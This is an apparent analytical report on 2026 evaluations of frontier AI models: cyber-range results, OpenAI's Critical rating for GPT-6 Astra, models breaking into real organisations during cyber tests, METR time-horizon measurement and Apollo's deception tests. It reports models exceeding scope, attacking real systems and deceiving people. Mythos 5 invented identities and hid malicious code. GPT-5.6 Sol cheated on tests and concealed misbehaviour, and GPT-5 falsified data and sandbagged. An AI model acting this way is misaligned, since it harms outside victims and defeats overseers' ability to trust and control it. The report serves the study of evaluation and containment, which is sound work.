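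Scores also depend on how much computing testers allow. UK AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The institute and the security firm Irregular had found that testers need to set high token limits to see what recent models can do. In July 2026 AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag by an unintended shortcut may look more skilled than it is, so staff need to read the run records as well as count the flags.

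### Mythos Preview on the 32-step range

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 when the institute first reported on it.

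| Model | Complete runs | True success rates that fit the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals are wide because ten runs are so few. If a model's true success rate is 50%, ten runs have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which 176 have three or fewer successes (1 with none, 10 with one, 45 with two and 120 with three). Such a model would therefore score 3 or lower about 17% of the time. A model with a true rate of only 10% would score 3 or higher about 7% of the time, so a result of 3 in 10 does not clearly rule out either rate.

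The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence on its own. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, the average of their two results, chance would produce a gap of three or more in either direction about 26% of the time. But the newer version also finished the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on computers that control physical equipment. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure showed little about how well it could attack industrial systems.

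More runs would narrow the intervals. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 runs, its true success rate would be between about 21% and 40%. But all the runs would be on the same network, so they would not show how the model would do on a different one.

UK AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute also expected test ranges without defences to become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

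The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

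### Who rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level above "High", called "Critical". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises the criteria for cyber security. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them by itself, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

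On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It then investigated further. In its own tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of an operating system hardened against attack. From the evidence as a whole, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

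OpenAI set the threshold, investigated whether Astra had reached it and gave the rating. A developer that rates its own model normally has a reason to give a low rating, because a high one brings expensive safeguards and delays. Astra's high rating is therefore easier to believe than a low one would have been, although a company may also see some commercial benefit in a model known for exceptional ability.

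Irregular, an outside firm, tested GPT-6 Astra on its FrontierCyber benchmark. The challenges have four levels, from Easy to Elite, and may require a model to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges. Astra still failed most of the Medium and Hard ones, and neither model solved an Elite challenge.

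This can be consistent with a rating of Critical, because OpenAI's threshold concerns whether a model can do certain things, while Irregular's benchmark score shows how often it succeeds over a varied set of tasks. A model that fails most attempts could still be dangerous if it succeeds against a few important targets.

More worryingly, Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in widely used programs and mobile systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed them. This is strong evidence of skill because Astra could not have memorised the answers from published work. Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

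### Unrequested attacks in simulation

UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task without being asked, which is a separate question from whether it is able to. The institute did so after several incidents in 2026 in which models that were only meant to complete a cyber test attacked real systems outside it.

For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI tested Astra before its public release and with its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks, switched off. The institute used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so none of Astra's actions could reach a real system. Astra was asked only to complete a cyber evaluation, not to attack anything beyond it.

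Astra nevertheless carried out a full supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people will install, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these rates, and also that Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

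Vague instructions do not fully explain this behaviour. After UK AISI rewrote them to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

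UK AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that notices it is in a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can be hurt, or it might behave better because it suspects a test. This also affects comparisons between models, since Astra may notice more often than its predecessors. Based on the records of the runs and the earlier real incidents, the institute thought Astra might attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

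OpenAI had described Astra very differently in the system card, calling it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The evidence included a simulation built on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions or get round controls in browsing and office work.

Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI's figures come from everyday work, while UK AISI modelled its scenarios on cyber tests that had already gone wrong. A model could become more reliable in general but less reliable in a rare situation, and the decline would barely affect an average over thousands of ordinary tasks. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra's higher rate may be partly because it is a better hacker than Sol.

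Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks, pointed out that OpenAI's system card described independent evaluations with these findings but that its launch announcement left them out. UK AISI's own report appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. Until then, anyone who read only the announcement would have had a much better impression of Astra.

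The finding did not settle the Critical rating, which concerns what a model can do. It bears more on what OpenAI must do next, because the company's plan for models at this level covers both criminals who misuse the model and a model that acts without authorisation. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the behaviour. UK AISI thought that isolating and monitoring the model might also be necessary, but that both measures could become less reliable as models improve. It also acknowledged that scenarios based on past incidents cannot reveal new kinds of failure.

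### A range with no planted route

UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, removes one of the main weaknesses of The Last Ones. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with up-to-date protections and no deliberate route to the goal. UK AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

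In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated fault. Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate below about 74% unlikely.

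A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At those prices, all 23 successful runs would have cost less than $7,000. The scarce resource in such a test is the expertise to build a good range, and models cracked this one within a very short time.

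The models also succeeded in a way that the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges, by forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to check them and making their own tools. They had to find a route that the designers did not know existed, whereas on a range with a planted route a model may succeed by recognising a familiar kind of weakness.

Zero Energy still differed from a real company in ways that helped an attacker. Its machines ran automatic protection, but nobody monitored them or responded to attacks. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well with the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, though it is harder to judge how that affected the difficulty.

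The most awkward flaw was a set-up error that let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. They therefore began roughly where an intruder would be after getting past the outer defences, so the test does not show that either Astra could have got in from outside. The comparison between the models is still fair if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, which seems likely. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

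The lack of internet access may also have held the models back. UK AISI kept the internet off throughout, which is safer but less realistic. In an earlier range test of GPT-5.6 Sol, it had allowed live access so that the model could download tools as a human attacker would, OpenAI explains. A larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it might also have improved the results. UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

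Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as cautioning that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

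OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. That is true, and the institute had itself made the point about safeguards. Stricter safeguards limit what customers can get from the model today, but they don't reduce what someone could do with it after stealing it or defeating the safeguards.

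The result also came too late to influence OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra, made about three months earlier. The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare wrote in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that the models' behaviour supports that rating. The behaviour fits one part of the rating's definition, a new kind of attack on a hardened target, carried out from a general goal. However, a simulated network without defenders is an easier target than the definition seems to describe.

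### Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China

UK AISI needed the developers' cooperation to test Mythos Preview and Astra, but did not need the same cooperation for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment on 23 July. CAISI (2026) does not mention any agreement with Moonshot.

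CAISI, the American centre, had already evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. It found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but was still behind the leading American models.

The institutes gave Kimi K3 two main tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

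The ExploitBench gap is far too large to be due to chance. The single finish on the range shows that the model can complete it, but not how reliably, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when someone directed it and gave it access.

K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June, which averaged 11 steps on the range. K3's 17 is close to the 16 achieved by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. This lag is similar to the one UK AISI reported earlier in July, when it estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. It put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

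If open-weight models continue to lag by the same amount, one could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in the first half of 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that UK AISI similarly forecast that comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models that year. Users could remove any safeguards from such a model, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the institutes' tests.

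CAISI rightly called the assessment preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They also tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, which was the right choice for comparing ability, but a person using the public versions would meet more refusals than the scores reflect.

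### Gains and losses without the developer

An institute can test a model that anyone can use without negotiating for access. The developer does not set a deadline, choose which version to supply or approve the text. The two institutes published their findings on K3 a week after its release, and they could say plainly that its safeguards had failed to prevent attacks. TechInformed reports that K3's weights later became public. Once a model's weights are public, an institute can also run it on its own computers for as long as it likes, retrain it to look for hidden abilities and study its internal workings. This is deeper access than almost any assessor has had to a closed model. Other researchers can also repeat the tests.

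The timing of the K3 tests was worse, however, because the model was already available when they began. The institutes could examine Mythos Preview and Astra while the developers still controlled who used them. Once anyone can download a model's weights, testers who find a dangerous capability can only warn defenders to prepare. UK AISI had planned to run its usual comparison of open-weight models on K3 after the weights were released, when the developer could no longer withhold them.

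An institute also loses information that only the developer has, such as how it trained the model and how well the model did in internal tests. Without those results for comparison, testers may not notice that their methods are underestimating the model's ability. If they send private tasks to a model on the developer's servers before the weights are public, the developer may be able to keep the tasks and train later models on them.

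The institute may also find that nobody acts on the result. OpenAI described how it would protect a model like Astra, and it answered UK AISI's findings in public. Moonshot had not asked for the assessment of K3 and had not promised to respond. Such a test therefore mainly serves people who defend networks, and governments that want to know how far foreign developers have come. This government interest could give the American centre a bias of its own, since it is part of the Commerce Department and compares Chinese models with those of American companies. A joint test with the British and a public benchmark make it easier for others to check the comparison.

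## Cyber tests that reached real organisations in 2026

By late July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into the systems of real organisations while taking cyber tests. Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, had set up those tests. In a separate incident in July, models that UK AISI was testing tried to deceive real people.

### How the break-ins came to light

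On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then began searching the records of its own cyber tests on 23 July for anything similar. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day because some records suggested that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three break-ins. It notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

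Irregular had built the test environments, which had internet access, although Anthropic had written in the prompt that they were simulations without it. The models had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products. The search covered 141,006 runs, and the break-ins happened in six.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In each run it noted in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. In the fifth run Mythos 5, a later model, uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Mythos 5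 then used to gain further access. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these cases dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed either.

Anthropic's first search also missed some runs that had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting records for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in among them, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. As SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* explains, the model had accidentally disabled its own target, which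 made the task impossible. After eight failed attempts to leave the exercise, it attacked a stranger's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

Irregular found that the fault had affected other customers. It told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website, again because the site had the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI made this public on 4 August.

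A day later, a Meta spokesperson told CNN that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given a model called Muse Spark access to the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model then exploited a weakness in another company's security. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery noted that Meta had not confirmed this or released a full incident report.

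Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported its case. It confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In one run, the model guessed a password at a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In two other runs, it found the other companies' login details online and used them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose the break-ins publicly because they had not harmed the companies, though it made sure all three knew. Google also did not consider this misalignment, in which the model's own behaviour is at fault, because Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real service.

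| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three cases) | From April | Its own search, 23 to 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic (fourth case) | January | Its own search, August | 9 September |
| OpenAI | Unclear | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Unclear | From Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

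The late July dates for Meta and Google come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Without OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which concerned a different test, the cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### UK AISI's own incident

UK AISI's incident began on 25 July, two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations. It mostly involved an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, so the halt had not extended to the institute's work. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. They had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

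In 10 of the runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. OpenAI says that in one of those two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly questioned the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside a sealed environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that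 in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had begun up to three days before the alert. The institute had no monitoring in place for the test itself.

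Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 UK AISI runs, or about one in five, compared with one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's search. UK AISI counted any unauthorised action, while Anthropic counted actual break-ins. UK AISI's runs were also linked, since one agent left messages and accounts online that later ones found and used. But the gap is so large that the test conditions probably mattered a great deal. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. The model also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

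### Why nobody stopped the models sooner

All these tests had at most one real barrier between the model and the outside world. At Irregular, that barrier was the network setting, which was wrong. UK AISI staff had deliberately removed theirs after judging the risk acceptable based on earlier, weaker models. The institute admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

The prompts made the problem worse. Anthropic had falsely told Claude that it had no internet access, but had not told it to stay off the internet or listed which systems it could attack. This gave Claude some reason to treat what it saw online as part of the exercise. UK AISI named the networks that were in bounds, but did not explain what the models were allowed to do with their internet connection.

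Anthropic first concluded from this that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also regrets relying on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

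The same experiments make it less reassuring that the research model stopped by itself, because it usually went on attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Google's argument that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases deserves similar caution until somebody repeats those runs.

Monitoring should have caught the break-ins that the network setting allowed, but monitoring a hacking test is hard. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that the test records are full of attacks, nearly all legitimate, so ordinary security software flags almost everything. The break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

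Checking a sample of the records is little help with events this rare. If Anthropic had picked 1,000 of its 141,006 runs at random, the sample would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad ones. A 95% chance of including at least one would have required checking about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. A person could not read that many, so software has to check every run against what the test permits.

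### Who was responsible for containing the tests

The agreement between a developer and an assessor should settle whether a test has internet access, which systems the model may attack and who checks the set-up. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI quotes its contract with Irregular, but the agreement on these points was evidently poor. Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Irregular considers internet access essential to some realistic tests. It now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which they presumably had not done clearly enough before.

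Irregular was responsible for sealing the network and inventing fictional targets, and it accepts that it did neither properly. Its staff normally check that a fictional company's name is not already in use, but they missed a little-known website. Irregular also says it usually has to run thousands of simulations and report within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checking.

The developer supplies the model and decides to switch off its filters, so it has good reason to check that the test is contained. Anthropic had the records of its runs but did not look at them closely enough, and it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample after a test. It had spent much of the spring tightening its security, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic wrote in July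 that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. Meta's statement mentioned only Irregular's mistake. That mistake was real, but Anthropic's attitude is better for a developer, because a developer can insist on checks before it hands over a model.

Irregular's account differs from Anthropic's in two respects. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic found that its first three incidents each came from a different scenario. An open connection in several scenarios suggests a general weakness in how Irregular set up its tests, which is more serious than one badly chosen name. Irregular also thinks the main incident shows nothing notable about how any model behaves, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. The poor protection explains why the models succeeded, but not why they continued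 after noticing that the target was real.

Irregular either had little freedom to inform the public or chose not to use it. It wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment before publishing. The Record complained that the post contained nothing new and did not say how many incidents there had been. The Record's article lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having come forward, so Google's part was apparently still secret. An assessor that depends on developers for income is badly placed to announce a problem that one of them wants to keep quiet, even when the victims are outsiders. UK AISI had no such customer and published its own mistakes a week after finding them.

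Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if an organisation hacked by an AI agent filed a criminal complaint. A court might then have to decide how to divide the blame between the developer and the assessor.

### New rules for running the tests

By 31 August, less than six weeks after the halt, Anthropic had allowed external cyber evaluations to resume. It had asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and the assessor should verify this before each one. The assessor should also confirm beforehand that the task can be solved, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Prompts should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Software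 should monitor each run in real time and end it if the model breaks these limits.

Sealing the network alone would have prevented the Irregular break-ins. In UK AISI's case, where the open connection was deliberate, the other measures would have mattered more. Anthropic tested its own new monitors on the records of its first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it classed the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

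The practices also give the developer more influence over how realistic outside tests are. An assessor who wants internet access for a pre-release model now has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. This is sensible for safety, and because the assessor does the monitoring, it need not show the developer its private tasks.

UK AISI made similar changes. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way and auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. It later ran its Zero Energy tests without internet access. METR also checked its past evaluations and reported in a security update that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

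A standard for the whole field was still being planned in August. OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing and to bring together national institutes, independent assessors and other developers to agree on shared practices. Irregular announced a white paper on containing cyber tests, and OpenAI said it would contribute. Anthropic's rules apply only to tests of Anthropic's models. Until developers agree on common rules, an assessor that works for four of them may have to follow four different sets.

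## Autonomy and deception: METR and Apollo Research

Judging whether a model can do a week of programming alone, or whether it deceives the people it works for, takes AI researchers rather than the biologists or weapons scientists needed to judge whether it has helped a weapon maker. Developers already employ plenty of AI researchers, and Apollo Research accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models and is not central to a company's products, so an outside group can gather the expertise in one place and use it for several developers.

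The model may also distort the results if it detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, or if it finds a way to score well without doing the task. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model does what people intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on these benchmarks.

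### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of software tasks and uses their times as the task lengths. The model then attempts the same tasks as an agent, and METR records how often it succeeds. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the success rates. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

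The curve has a simple form. If *h* is the model's time horizon, *t* is the length of a task, and *k* is a number that sets how steeply success falls, then:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so *k* is about 0.58, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

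| Length of task for a skilled person | Success rate implied for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

With a horizon of nearly five hours, the model would fail half of five-hour jobs and a fifth of half-hour ones, so the horizon does not mean that a user could leave it alone with five-hour jobs. The horizon is also sensitive to small changes in performance because the curve is shallow. If the model did ten percentage points better on tasks of about five hours and the curve kept its slope, its horizon would double.

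For the strongest models, the estimate depends mostly on long tasks, which are expensive to time because a person has to complete them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. With so few long tasks, a handful of doubtful results can still change the estimate substantially.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

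METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day of the model's limited release. OpenAI had given METR the final version and a helpful-only version, the model's unedited written reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for outside testing. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for an earlier project.

METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's result varied enormously depending on how METR scored these attempts.

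| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester excludes those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, differences this large change the estimated time horizon several-fold.

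Each method makes a doubtful assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would never have solved the task honestly, which probably makes it look weaker than it is. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for tasks it didn't solve honestly. Leaving the attempts out can also skew the estimate, because a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. In this case, excluding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate rules out very little. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success.

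METR therefore did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, it had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to just under six hours.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are weaker evidence than a successful test by METR would have been. The scores came from the developer, and relying on the trend means assuming that the new model is not a sudden jump, which is one of the things a pre-deployment test should check. The conclusion may well be right, but METR did not reach it independently of OpenAI.

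OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training that makes the model more persistent. OpenAI's summary in the system card reports METR's doubts and links to the full text, but leaves out the three estimates and METR's observation that Sol also concealed misbehaviour. In UK AISI's hacking tests, however, Sol attempted to cheat less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (12% of samples compared with 15%).

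METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI can detect crude cheating and is willing to report it, OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught it to hide them. However, a model that schemes well would be much harder to catch than one that cheats clumsily on a programming task. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR acknowledged that a traditional pre-deployment test cannot show whether models are learning to evade detection, because finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

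The measurement problem continued after Sol. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Apollo's tests for deception

Apollo Research puts a model in an invented situation where deceiving somebody would help it reach a goal, then checks whether the model deceives them. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that in 2025 tests, GPT-5 sometimes submitted false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It also underperformed in tests where a good score would have led to it losing some of its abilities. It did these things less often than OpenAI's older model o3.

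In such tests, GPT-5's deceptive behaviour depended significantly on the goals in its system prompt, which might strongly state that it had only one goal and nothing else mattered. Few customers write instructions like that, so the rates are poor estimates of how often a model deceives people in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models in the same scenario or showing that a model is capable of deception at all.

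Apollo's most serious warning came in 2025, about an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, that version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, a rare public case of an assessor recommending against a release. Anthropic released a later version on 22 May. The results Apollo lists for Claude Opus 4 come only from the early version, so they do not show how much the released version had improved.

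Since then, Apollo's conclusions have become more limited. In December 2025 it judged that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. Two months later GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on Apollo's tests of sabotage in AI research and outperformed the human baselines. In the summaries it has published since, Apollo has not argued that a model is incapable of such harm. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it concluded only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than with the older models it tested. Such a comparison can miss a danger that the older models share, or one that grows slightly with each release.

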